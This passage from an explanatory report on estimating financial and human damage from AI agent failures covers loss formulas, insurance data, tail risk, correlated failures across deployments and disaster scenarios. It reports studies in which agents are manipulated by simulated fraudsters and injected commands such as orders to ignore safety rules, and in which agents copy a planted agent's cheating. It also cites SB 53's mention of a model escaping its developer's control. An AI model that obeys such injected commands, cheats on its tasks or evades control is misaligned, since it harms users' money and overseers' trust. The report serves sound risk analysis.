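Suppose an old exchange rate makes the office agent overpay foreign invoices by 5%. A firm pays $2 million of these invoices before anyone notices, and it never gets back a fifth of the excess. The effect is 5%, the exposure is $2 million and the vulnerability is one fifth, so the firm loses 0.05 × 2,000,000 × 0.2, or $20,000. (All figures for the office agent are still invented.)

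Each component has its own remedies. Zanotti and colleagues give the examples of banning asbestos, which removes a hazard, and closing a damaged bridge, which reduces exposure. The firm can't correct the provider's exchange rates, but it can reduce its exposure by checking foreign payments weekly. It can also reduce its vulnerability with contracts that require suppliers to return overpayments.

Relying on AI can itself make an organisation vulnerable. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) describes a claim that the insurer Allianz Commercial handled after an outage hit a large retailer's supply chain platform. AI did not cause the outage, but the retailer used AI on that platform for forecasting, inventory and warehouse work. Its distribution centres switched to paper, picked the wrong products and fell behind. According to Allianz, dependence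 on AI contributed more to the loss than the outage did.

The formula is only a first approximation because vulnerability often rises with the size of the loss. A firm with $50,000 in the bank can survive losing $20,000. If it loses $60,000, it can't pay wages and may have to close, so the damage is much more than three times as large.

### One slip in three workplaces

The same mistake, such as the dropped decimal point described earlier, does different damage in different workplaces. The damage also depends on who notices the mistake and what they can still undo.

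| | Clinic | Building firm | Software team |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent does | Records a dose of 25 milligrams instead of 2.5 | Pays $125,000 instead of $1,250 | Sets a daily limit on rented computing at $5,000 instead of $50 |
| Who might notice | Pharmacist, nurse, patient | Supplier, bookkeeper, bank | Whoever reads the computing bill |
| What people can undo | The record, but not a dose already taken | The payment, if the supplier cooperates | The limit, but usually not the spending |

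If a pharmacist at the clinic questions the dose, a five-minute phone call can correct the mistake. If the pharmacist misses it, the patient may take ten times the right dose every day until someone connects the symptoms with the prescription. The harm depends on the drug and the patient, since a dose that makes one person drowsy could kill someone whose kidneys are failing.

The building firm's loss is large from the start, but an honest supplier will return the extra $123,750. A delay could still do harm, because the firm may need that money for wages on Friday. If the payment had gone to a thief, the bank might have been able to stop it within hours, but probably not after the thief had moved the money.

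The software team's wrong spending limit does no harm until a program spends more than the correct limit would allow. Suppose a faulty test program starts on Friday evening and rents as many computers as it can. By Monday evening it has spent $15,000, when the correct limit would have stopped it at $150. The loss grows by about $5,000 a day, so an alarm that goes off after an hour would be more useful than a slightly more accurate model.

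An analyst should therefore also estimate how long each failure is likely to go unnoticed and how long people have to undo it. If a clinic keeps backups of its records for 30 days, it can correct a wrong entry that someone finds on day 29 but may have no correct copy left on day 31. Delay can also make an attack much more expensive. According to *Allianz* (2026), the insurer's press release on LiveNews.co.nz, an AI-enhanced ransomware attack that progresses to data theft and encryption can cost 1,000 times as much as an incident that the victim detects and contains early.

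### Breaking a loss into parts

People who estimate the cost of a fraud tend to count the stolen money and forget the other losses. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a method from information security, provides a checklist. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, an industry standard based on FAIR, distinguishes six forms of loss. The table applies them to a fraud in which a hidden instruction makes the agent pay a thief.

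| Form of loss | In the example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | The firm still owes the real supplier the stolen amount | $7,000 |
| Response | Staff, a security specialist and the bank investigate | $2,000 |
| Productivity | Staff pay invoices by hand for two days | $1,000 |
| Fines and judgments | A client sues because the agent also leaked its building plans | $60,000, in one case in 20 |
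| Reputation | The same client takes future work elsewhere | $40,000, in one case in 20 |
| Competitive advantage | A rival learns how the firm calculates its bids | None here |

The $10,000 in the first three rows is what The Open Group calls *primary loss*, which follows directly from the event. *Secondary loss* arises when others, such as customers or regulators, react to it. The analyst estimates how often a primary loss leads to a secondary one and how much the secondary loss then costs. In the example, the expected total is

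$$10{,}000 + 0.05 \times 100{,}000 = 15{,}000 \text{ dollars}$$

Nineteen out of 20 frauds cost $10,000, but the average is $15,000 because the remaining one costs much more. Secondary losses can also cause further losses. The Open Group gives the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed in 2002 as its losses mounted.

The checklist also helps avoid overestimating the damage. If a shop's website is down for an hour, some customers will come back later, so the shop loses only part of that hour's sales.

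FAIR's main weakness for a horizontal analysis is that it counts only the losses of one party, the *primary stakeholder*. If that party is a clinic, a patient's injury counts as a loss only if the patient, a regulator or someone else reacts. If it is the provider, and its contracts cap its liability at a year's fees, a fraud that ruins a customer may hardly appear in the analysis. An analyst who wants to cover everyone can repeat the exercise for patients, customers and suppliers, but has to avoid counting compensation twice. If a clinic pays an injured patient $50,000, the payment moves part of the loss from the patient to the clinic without adding to the total.

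### Harm without a market price

Some harms have no direct price, such as the pain an overdose causes or the job or marriage someone can lose when their diagnosis leaks. Enríquez (2025), in *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*, suggests studying how data protection authorities set their sanctions, because they have to judge how much harm people suffered, and their fines give the analyst figures to use. But a fine also depends on the company's size and conduct, and nobody fines a company for a leak that stays hidden. Sanctions are therefore a reasonable guide to what a leak will cost the clinic, but a poor guide to how much it harms the patient.

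To put a monetary value on deaths, governments often use the *value of a statistical life*, which economists derive from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of dying. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $130 for a measure that is expected to prevent one death among them. Together they would pay $13 million, which is the value of one statistical life. The US Department of Transportation uses a figure of about this size, while British transport planning uses one several times lower.

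The case for such a figure is that every safety budget trades money against lives, whether or not anyone admits it. Without a stated value, a government may spend $50 million per life saved on one road and refuse to spend $1 million on another. There are several objections:

- Rich people can pay more for safety, so the method could value their lives more highly. Governments usually avoid this by using one figure for everybody in the country.
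- Few people can judge sensibly what a change of one in 100,000 is worth to them.
- A worker who takes a dangerous job for higher pay has at least had some choice. A patient whose clinic installs an agent may never have heard of it.

The lack of consent is the hardest objection to answer, because no adjustment to the figure would resolve it. But it affects whether a risk is acceptable, not how large the risk is.

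An analyst can avoid much of the dispute by reporting deaths, money and lost service separately. Suppose the provider can afford only one of two safeguards. A dose check would prevent one death every ten years on average, and a payment check would save $800,000 a year, or $8 million over the same period. The dose check is better for anyone who values a life at more than $8 million, so people can disagree about the exact value and still agree on the decision. The dose check is the better choice at the American figure but not at the British one.

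Separate figures also show harms that a total would hide, such as 300 hours in which clinics couldn't see patients, but they make a long list of failures hard to rank. As a compromise, *AI Harmonics* (2025) ranks the affected groups by how severe the harm to them could be, without assigning it a monetary value. A ranking is easier to agree on than an amount, but it can't show whether ten mild injuries matter more than one severe one.

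### Severity bands and California's threshold

When data are scarce, a figure such as $43,700 is far more precise than the evidence supports. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend estimating severity in bands that each cover about an order of magnitude, such as $10,000 to $100,000. Analysts who need a single number usually take the square root of the product of the band's two limits, which is about $31,600 here. If the true cost falls within the band, it differs from this number by a factor of at most 3.2.

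Harm bands need a scale that fits the system. Wisakanto and colleagues assess risks to society as a whole, so their six harm levels start at $10 million and end above $400 trillion. Nearly every failure of the office agent would fall below the lowest level. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests bands such as 0 to 10 deaths and 11 to 100, which at a clinic would put a harmless mistake in the same band as one that killed ten patients.

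*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses a five-level scale with more detail at the lower end. It describes each level separately for different kinds of harm, which helps people from different fields give consistent ratings. The lowest level covers minor injuries, financial losses below $10,000, brief local disruption and contained breaches of basic data. But the scale still implies rough monetary values for other harms, because anyone who puts minor injuries and a $9,000 loss on the same level is judging them to be about equally bad.

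The highest loss band often has no upper limit, which can distort the total. If the band is "over $1 million" and the analyst counts every event in it as $1 million, the estimate leaves out $49 million of a $50 million loss.

California's Senate Bill 53 uses a single threshold instead of a scale. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced, will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing property damage or losses of over $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

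- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something else without it that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

The threshold counts serious injuries as well as deaths, though people sometimes shorten it to "50 deaths". It also applies only to the listed types of incident, which narrows it a great deal. If a faulty update to the office agent caused overdoses that seriously injured 60 patients, the number of injuries would meet the threshold, but an unintentional dosing error probably wouldn't fit any item on the list.

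An earlier version of the bill, described in a California State Assembly committee analysis, set the threshold for people at more than 100 and the threshold for money at the same $1 billion. Dividing the money by the number of people gives about $10 million per person in the earlier version and $20 million in the law. The legislature did not present either figure as the price of a life, but any threshold that combines people and money implies an exchange rate between them.

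The threshold is useful for deciding which risks the largest developers must assess and disclose. It can't replace an estimate of severity, because it treats a risk of 40 deaths the same as a risk of none. The law's incident-reporting rules partly make up for this. If a developer loses control of a frontier model and even one person dies or is injured, the developer must tell the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

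### Money lost in simulated frauds

Most tests of AI agents count successful attacks but don't measure the damage each one does. In *SEA*, He, Han and colleagues (November 2026) measured both. They simulated more than 30 apps in eight areas of life, including payments, shopping, travel and work. A language model played a fraudster who posed as someone the user might trust, such as a parent in hospital, and tried to talk the user's agent into sending money or revealing secrets. Half of the 320 tasks were in Chinese and half in English.

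In the Chinese tasks, workplace attacks had the lowest success rate, 31.7%, compared with 57.1% for payment apps. But the workplace had the second-highest loss per successful attack, after payment apps. An analyst who ranked the eight areas by success rate would put the workplace last and might give it the weakest protection. The success rate also depended on the language. In the English tasks, 65.0% of workplace attacks succeeded.

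Models with similar attack success rates can also lose very different amounts. In the Chinese tasks, attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 35.0% of cases and against Kimi 2.5 in 36.2%. The average loss per task was 142 yuan for Claude and 864 yuan for Kimi, about six times as much.

He and colleagues then let the fraudster add injected commands, such as an order to ignore safety rules. Attacks on Kimi now succeeded 66.2% of the time, but the average loss fell to 577 yuan. Most of the other models also lost less money, although GPT-5.4 lost about nine times as much as before. According to the researchers, a patient fraudster starts with a small request, perhaps a 50-yuan fee, and works up to thousands. An injected command cuts this short, because the agent either quickly sends a small amount or treats the request as suspicious and refuses. A defence that stops injected commands could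 therefore prevent many successful attacks but save little money.

The amounts don't carry over to real firms because all the money was simulated, and the designers chose both the sums the fraudsters asked for and the account balances. Losses also vary widely between stories. In *Multimodal-SEA* (2026), a related test with forged images and documents, one agent lost $65 to a fake pharmacy bill and another lost $7,000 to a fake retirement account contribution. The largest loss in a single conversation in the first study was a little over 40,000 yuan, or roughly $6,000. According to Hinton, the engineering firm Arup lost £20 million in 2024 when a deepfake video call deceived an employee in Hong Kong. An agent that sent the same money would have caused the same loss.

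### Why the typical loss is misleading

Cases like Arup's are rare, but they can make up much of the total. The Open Group notes that most losses involving information systems are small, with a remote chance of a very large one. A common way to model this is a *lognormal distribution*, in which the logarithm of the loss follows the familiar bell curve. It has two parameters: the median, which half of the losses exceed, and σ (sigma), which measures the spread. The mean is

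$$\text{mean} = \text{median} \times e^{\sigma^2/2}$$

Suppose a successful attack on the office agent has a median cost of $10,000 and σ is 2. About two thirds of attacks then cost between $1,350 and $73,900, and one in 100 costs more than about $1 million. The mean is $10,000 × e², or about $73,900. This is over seven times the median, and about 84% of attacks cost less than this.

If 250 attacks succeed in a year, as in the email example, the expected total is 250 × $73,900, or $18.5 million. Multiplying by the median instead would give $2.5 million. The median is useful for describing what a typical fraud costs, but not for estimating the total.

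The spread matters even more than the median:

| σ | Mean loss | Expected cost of 250 attacks | Share of the cost from the worst 1% of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $16,500 | $4.1 million | 9% |
| 2 | $73,900 | $18.5 million | 37% |
| 3 | $900,000 | $225 million | 75% |

The median is $10,000 in every row. An analyst can estimate σ by asking a fraud specialist for the median and for the amount that only one loss in 20 exceeds. If the answers are $10,000 and $270,000, the ratio is 27, and σ is the natural logarithm of 27 divided by 1.645, or about 2. (The 1.645 comes from the bell curve, where one value in 20 lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the middle.)

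Small samples tend to miss the most expensive cases. A set of 20 past frauds has an 82% chance of containing none from the worst 1%. With σ at 2, the losses in such a set would average about $47,000, more than a third below the true mean, and an analyst could not detect the gap from the data.

A lognormal curve also has no upper limit, so it can produce losses larger than a small firm could suffer, such as $50 million. The analyst should cap the losses at a realistic maximum. The effect of a cap also shows why payment limits are so valuable. A limit that kept every loss to at most $100,000 would change the outcome of only about one attack in eight, but it would reduce the mean loss from $73,900 to about $27,100 and the yearly total from $18.5 million to $6.8 million. The median would stay at $10,000, so an analyst who looked only at typical losses would miss the benefit.

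### What insurance claims leave out

Insurers' records of real losses, which seem like the natural source for damage estimates, don't match businesses' concern about AI. AI rose from tenth place to second in Allianz's 2026 survey of business risks, but current claims data would not place it among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers, according to LiveNews.co.nz. Either businesses overestimate the risk or the claims data leave out many AI losses.

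AI losses are probably undercounted, partly because insurers file them under other types of cover. If an AI agent pays a fraudster, the claim may fall under crime or cyber insurance, and a claim over a faulty driver-assistance system may fall under product liability. Hinton reports that most insurers aren't set up to track claims that involve AI, and that staff often use AI tools without approval or records, which makes it hard to trace AI's part in a loss. Allianz's *AI Risk* adds that AI probably played a role in many incidents where nobody can prove it.

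Allianz proposes sorting AI losses into four types. The office agent could be involved in all of them.

| Type of loss | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The AI system is the main cause | The agent pays the wrong amount |
| Related | AI is a material factor in a wider legal, business or governance problem | Shareholders sue the provider for exaggerating what the agent can do |
| Accelerated | AI helps someone do harm | A fraudster uses AI to write convincing invoices |
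| Dependency | Something else fails, and reliance on AI makes it worse | The mail host goes down, and nobody remembers how to pay by hand |

To estimate the damage from the agent's own errors, an analyst should count the direct losses and leave out most others. If insurers labeled every claim that involved AI as "AI", the total would mix the agent's mistakes with frauds that used AI.

Even with perfect labels, insurance payments would understate the damage, because a policy pays only part of a loss. Suppose all 250 frauds hit insured firms, and each policy pays the part of a loss between $25,000 and $1 million. About 169 of the frauds cost less than $25,000, so the insurer never hears of them. For the other 81, it pays about $10.9 million in an average year. The firms lose $18.5 million, so the insurer's payments would leave out about 40% of the damage even if every firm claimed everything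 it could.

Claims can also take years to settle, and uninsured firms make none. A firm's own accounts may be incomplete too. The Open Group observes that many organisations don't measure their losses, and that those that do often count only what is easy to measure, such as staff hours and replacement equipment.

Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's centre for AI claims, calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". Insurers benefit when businesses fear losses they might insure against, and nobody can calculate the unrecorded losses from the confirmed ones. But there are good reasons to think losses are undercounted, so an analyst can treat recorded claims as a minimum for past losses. To estimate the rest, the provider could ask a random sample of customers what each failure cost them, including failures they never reported to an insurer.

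## Adding up damage across many users and domains

Even a correct estimate of the average yearly loss for all customers doesn't show whether the losses come a few at a time or all at once. The provider of the office agent could budget for damage to 16 or 17 customers every year, but it might not survive a week in which all 1,650 suffer damage.

### The same average with different bad years

Suppose each of the 1,650 deployments has a 1% chance per year of a failure that costs $200,000. (These numbers are also invented.) The expected total is 1,650 × 0.01 × $200,000, or $3.3 million a year, whether or not the failures are independent.

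If the failures are independent, their number stays fairly close to the average of 16.5 a year. About one year in 100 has 27 or more, which cost at least $5.4 million. If all the failures have one cause, no deployment fails in 99 years out of 100, and every deployment fails in the remaining year, at a total cost of $330 million. The worst year in 100 is then about 60 times as expensive, although the average is the same.

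Past records are little help in telling the two cases apart in time. With a single shared cause, the provider has a 90% chance of going ten years without any loss, and would probably take that record as proof of an excellent product.

### The beta factor

A *common-cause failure* occurs when several parts or deployments fail together because they share something. Most products fall somewhere between the two extremes above. In 1975, the nuclear engineer Karl Fleming proposed a simple way to describe the cases in between. Reactors have spare pumps that can take over from broken ones, but a maintenance crew that makes the same mistake on every pump can disable them all. Fleming's *beta-factor model* splits each pump's failure probability $p$ into two parts:

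$$p = \underbrace{(1-\beta)\,p}_{\text{separate causes}} + \underbrace{\beta\, p}_{\text{shared cause}}$$

If β is 0.1 for the office agent, each deployment has a 0.9% chance of failing independently and a 0.1% chance of failing along with all the others. The $330 million year then comes once in 1,000 years, and the average stays at about $3.3 million.

Counting incidents can easily give the wrong β. Over 1,000 years, the deployments would suffer about 14,850 separate losses and one shared event with 1,650 losses. The shared event causes a tenth of all losses but is only one incident in about 15,000. A provider with a few years of records would probably have no shared event in them. Even after ten years without one, the provider could only conclude, with 95% confidence, that the yearly probability of a shared event is below about 26%. The provider therefore has to estimate β mostly by studying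 what the deployments share.

Deployments suffer losses at the same time only if they share both a weakness and a trigger. All copies of the agent may drop the decimal point on a smudged invoice, but smudged invoices reach different customers on different days, so these losses add up much like independent ones. Losses coincide when something reaches many customers at once, such as an update, a fraudster's mass mailing or a new invoice layout from a national electricity company.

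Uncertainty about a common failure rate also widens the range of totals, even without a shared trigger. If every deployment has the same yearly chance of failure, and the analyst thinks that chance is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%, the average total is still $3.3 million, but the worst year in 100 costs about $7 million instead of $5.4 million.

### Measuring the worst years

*Value at risk* at the 99% level is the largest amount that a year's losses have at least a 1% chance of reaching. *Expected shortfall* at the same level is the average loss in the worst 1% of years. Both describe the *tail loss*, the loss in rare, very bad cases, but they can differ greatly for the same product.

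| How the failures are connected | Average year | Value at risk | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | $3.3 million | $5.4 million | $5.6 million |
| A tenth of the probability shared | $3.3 million | $5.0 million | $38 million |
| All of it shared | $3.3 million | $330 million | $330 million |

In the middle row, value at risk is slightly lower than for independent failures, although the provider now faces a possible $330 million loss. That loss has a probability of one in 1,000, so value at risk, a one-in-100 measure, doesn't include it. The problem gets worse as β rises. If 99% of the probability were shared, disaster would come about once in 101 years and value at risk would be only $600,000. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1% of years, is more useful here because it includes the disaster. A tenth of those years cost $330 million and the rest about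 $5 million, so the average is $38 million.

Insurance regulators disagree about which measure to use. The European Union requires insurers to hold enough capital for a one-in-200 year, measured by value at risk, while Switzerland uses expected shortfall at the 99% level. In the middle row, the one-in-200 figure would be $5.2 million, so it too would exclude the disaster.

Expected shortfall depends heavily on events for which there are almost no data. If β were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the figure would fall from $38 million to about $22 million, and an analyst could not tell the two values apart from any realistic record. The analyst should therefore report the disaster itself next to either measure, with its cause, its cost and a rough range for its probability.

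### Mapping what deployments share

The analyst can look for shared causes by mapping what each deployment depends on:

1. List each deployment's model version, cloud region, tools, data feeds and update schedule.
2. Ask the suppliers of these components what they depend on in turn.
3. Count how many deployments rely on each component.
4. For each component, consider what would happen if it stopped, gave wrong results or came under an attacker's control. Estimate how many deployments would suffer, for how long and at what cost.
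5. Switch off a component in a drill and see whether the map predicted what stopped working.

A small part of the office agent's map might look like this.

| Deployments | Model | Cloud region | Data feed | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 clinics | Version 7 | East | Drug list | At once |
| 250 firms | Version 7 | East | Exchange rates | At once |
| 600 software teams | Version 7 | East | None | At once |
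| 400 software teams | Version 7 | West | None | A week later |

The second step matters because products with different brand names can contain the same component. A clinic that buys a backup agent from another company gains little if both agents run on the same model. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026), a paper about insurers' own use of AI, concludes that buying from several vendors doesn't diversify the risk from a shared underlying model. Customers often can't see which suppliers their vendors share. In British finance, the Critical Third Parties regime exists for such suppliers, and *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) expects it to cover major AI and cloud providers.

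The map leads to a list of shared events that the analyst can price.

| Event | Deployments hit | Loss for each | Total | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The feed supplies wrong exchange rates | 250 | $20,000 | $5 million | 2% |
| The East region is down for two days | 1,250 | $2,000 | $2.5 million | 5% |
| A bad update causes expensive errors everywhere | 1,650 | $200,000 | $330 million | 0.1% |

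This is more realistic than a single β, because most shared causes reach only some of the customers. It also helps identify remedies. The bad update costs $330,000 in an average year, more than the other two events combined. If the provider first sent each update to 80 customers and waited a week, a fault that showed up in that week would cost $16 million instead of $330 million. The delay wouldn't help with a fault that stays hidden until an attacker finds it.

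Slower updates also leave weaknesses in place for longer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes rapid patching as an underrated protection against losses that pile up, because a weakness has less time to do damage if developers rebuild the software every few months. A shared model also lets one correction protect every customer. The provider could reasonably send urgent security fixes to everyone at once and hold back new features for a trial.

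The loss per customer may change when a failure affects many customers at once. If the provider's support staff can help 20 customers a day, the last of 1,650 would wait about 83 working days. But 30 clinics that call on the same morning will reveal a fault much sooner than one clinic would. The analyst should therefore estimate the damage from a shared failure separately instead of multiplying the damage from a single customer's failure by the number of customers.

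### Whether different models fail alike

Companies with no supplier in common can still make the same mistake if their AI systems learned from similar data. In November 2026, the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen published *The AI resilience challenge*, a study of how losses from such mistakes could accumulate. It distinguishes *concentration*, in which companies depend on the same provider, from *correlation*, in which separate systems behave alike. According to *AI Resilience* (2026), the university's announcement of the study, failures could spread across entire industries.

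Cueto's *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (2026) reports that the study is based on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) adds that the study does not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost. The study is a good source of questions for a dependency map, but an analyst can't get a value for β from it.

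Measurements of models' mistakes provide stronger evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company tended to agree more often when wrong, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. These models are all old now, but the pattern gives no reason to expect better models to make more varied mistakes.

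Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring. Each firm used a model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. No firm would see this harm in its own records, since each one interviewed the applicants it ranked highest. However, some of the models' agreement on whom to reject is legitimate, because some applicants are unsuited to the job.

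*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that whether models agree more than expected depends on the baseline used for comparison. Two models that both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong will agree more often than a simple calculation predicts, even if nothing else connects them.

This caution applies especially to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), in which three companies' models forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means that errors rise and fall together perfectly. Earlier research typically found 0.1 to 0.3 for people. But Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. By this measure, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they shared no knowledge. The models, which included GPT-4o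 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are also several generations old.

The reason models agree matters less for a damage estimate, because an awkward invoice that every model gets wrong does the same damage whatever the reason. The larger problem is that these tests give all the models the same questions, whereas customers receive different documents at different times. The tests measure how far the models' weaknesses overlap but not how often the triggers coincide, so neither the 60% nor the 0.77 can be used as β.

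Correlation also limits what a provider gains from having many customers. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use a standard formula for the variance of an average over $N$ agents. If each agent's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between two agents is $\rho$, the variance is

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2$$

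The first term shrinks as agents are added, but the second stays the same. In the office agent example with β at 0.1, the losses of any two deployments have a correlation of about 0.1. Spreading the risk over 1,650 deployments therefore divides the variance of the average loss by only about ten, rather than by 1,650 as it would if the failures were independent.

Ross and colleagues estimated this correlation for seven models in 64 trading situations, after removing the part of each decision that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. More capable models behaved more alike. Even an unlimited number of models would have reduced the variance by only about half. Unlike Kim and colleagues, they found no significant effect of sharing a provider, but with only 21 pairs of models they could easily have missed one.

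### Many agents and one news feed

A shared source of information can trigger many systems at once. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which the true value of an asset jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. When AI traders had accurate information, the price followed the true value more closely as their share of the market grew.

The researchers then gave every agent the same eight comments in each round, all claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were AI agents, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline. With neutral comments, every order had pushed the price in the right direction, but now only 42% to 68% did, depending on the model. The agents' similarity, which had made the market more accurate when the information was good, made the error larger now that the information was bad.

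This was a severe test because every comment told agents to trade on the lower value and each simulated market contained only one AI model. Real feeds contain disagreement, and real traders use different systems.

False news has already moved markets. In 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House, and the S&P 500 index of US shares lost an estimated $136 billion in three minutes. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) found that fabricated news changed an AI trading agent's decision 62% of the time on average, and that a successful attack led the agent to commit about $16,000. If 10,000 customers ran such agents and every agent reacted this way, one false post would set off about $160 million of orders. But the study tested agents individually, mostly with the small, older model GPT-4o-mini, so the effect on a whole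 market is an inference.

### Failures that pass from agent to agent

A failure can also start in one place and spread. If each failing agent causes $r$ further failures on average, and $r$ is below 1, one initial failure leads to a total of

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

Spreading doubles the damage at an $r$ of 0.5 and multiplies it by ten at 0.9. At 1 or above, failures can go on spreading until few agents are left to reach. A small reduction in $r$ can therefore prevent more damage than a large reduction in the number of initial failures.

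The cheating experiments by Vaid, mentioned earlier, show this kind of spread. In the networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the final share was 12%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the shared record still cheated. Removing rejected work from the record, so that other agents never see it, might work better than rejection alone.

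The results varied between models and tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 did not copy the cheat in any of 84 cases, and none of the agents in the networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

The office agent's customers can't see each other's payments, so $r$ between customers should be close to zero. That would change if the provider added a shared memory of payments that clerks had approved, because one customer's mistake, once approved, could become an example for 1,649 others.

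### What the CrowdStrike outage cost

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike caused a well-documented common-cause failure, which did not involve AI, by sending a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. The update disabled about 8.5 million devices, according to Cueto. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand, and some airlines and hospitals needed days to recover.

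The insurance specialists Parametrix and CyberCube and the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter soon published estimates of the losses, and Delta Air Lines reported its own.

| Who estimated | Loss | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Parametrix | $5.4 billion | Direct losses of the largest 500 US companies, without Microsoft |
| Parametrix | $0.54 to $1.08 billion | The insured part of those losses |
| CyberCube | $0.4 to $1.5 billion | Insured losses under cyber policies |
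| Guy Carpenter | $0.3 to $1 billion | Insured losses |
| Delta | About $0.5 billion | Its own loss |

The highest estimate for a single event is 18 times the lowest, mainly because the estimates cover different things. None of them covers the total damage, since the $5.4 billion leaves out small businesses and almost everyone outside the United States, and the insured losses leave out whatever policies didn't pay. Estimates that cover roughly the same losses agree fairly well, although each range still spans a factor of two to four. A forecast for an AI failure that hasn't happened should have a range at least that wide.

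Delta's loss was more than half of the $860 million that Parametrix estimated for all the airlines on its list. Delta received the same faulty update as its competitors but took longer to recover. An analyst who assumes the same loss for every deployment in a shared event, as in the $330 million example, will miss such differences.

### Outages in the same week

Failures can coincide without a common cause. If a bank, an airline and a hospital group that all use AI agents have outages in the same week, the timing is weak evidence of a shared fault in the AI.

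Chance alone produces clusters of large outages. Suppose they happen at random, twice a week on average. A typical week has one, two or three, but there is a 94% chance that at least one week in a year will have five or more.

When errors appear at about the same time, that is a reason to look for a shared cause, and the dependency map shows where to look. If 30 clinics report wrong doses within hours of an update, the provider can check whether customers without the update have the same problem and whether the errors stop when it restores the old version. In the example map, the provider could compare the clinics with the 400 software teams that get updates a week later.

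### Prescribed disaster scenarios

Insurers dealt with rare, shared losses from hurricanes and terrorism long before AI. One of their methods is to describe a specific disaster in detail and estimate what it would cost, without first estimating how likely it is. The Lloyd's of London insurance market has studied such scenarios for decades. This method avoids the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience, which *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) calls the Lucretius problem.

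*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, August 2026) proposed that the US government do the same for AI. The proposal is modelled on the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which Congress created after the attacks of September 11, 2001 so that the government would share extreme losses with insurers. Every year, the Treasury publishes an imagined attack, and all but the smallest insurers must estimate what it would cost them. An outside organisation collects the answers and gives the Treasury anonymous totals.

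In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury specifies the coordinates of the crash and the kinds of buildings hit, and tells insurers to assume that the cloud service returns within a week. Because all insurers use the same details, their answers can be compared and added up. To answer, each insurer must also count all its affected customers together, including those it normally handles in separate departments.

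A scenario for the office agent could specify that an update on Monday makes the model misread one amount in ten and that nobody notices until Thursday. The provider could ask 50 customers of different kinds to estimate what they would lose, then scale up the answers for each sector. This would give a better estimate of the damage than the invented $200,000 per customer.

The main objection is that an AI catastrophe could be far larger and less predictable than a single attack, and could set off others. Carpenter and colleagues reply that an estimate for a large cyberattack or a biological weapon is useful whether or not AI was involved. That is a good answer about the damage, but it doesn't help estimate the probability. They also point out that terrorism seemed uninsurable in 2001, which is encouraging but weak evidence about AI. The terrorism program costs $4 million to $7 million a year,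 so trying something similar for AI would at least be cheap.

Underwriters are expected to restrain exaggerated fears because they put money behind their estimates. They may do so when estimating the cost of a given scenario, but the government would still choose how bad the scenario is. An AI version would also have to ask about uninsured losses, because an insurer whose policies exclude AI could truthfully report a loss of zero even if its customers went bankrupt.

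### Why insurers exclude AI losses

In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators to let them offer policies that exclude AI-related liabilities. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government measures to build up a market for AI insurance. Not all insurers are retreating, however. Cueto cites an August 2026 Reuters report that QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI.

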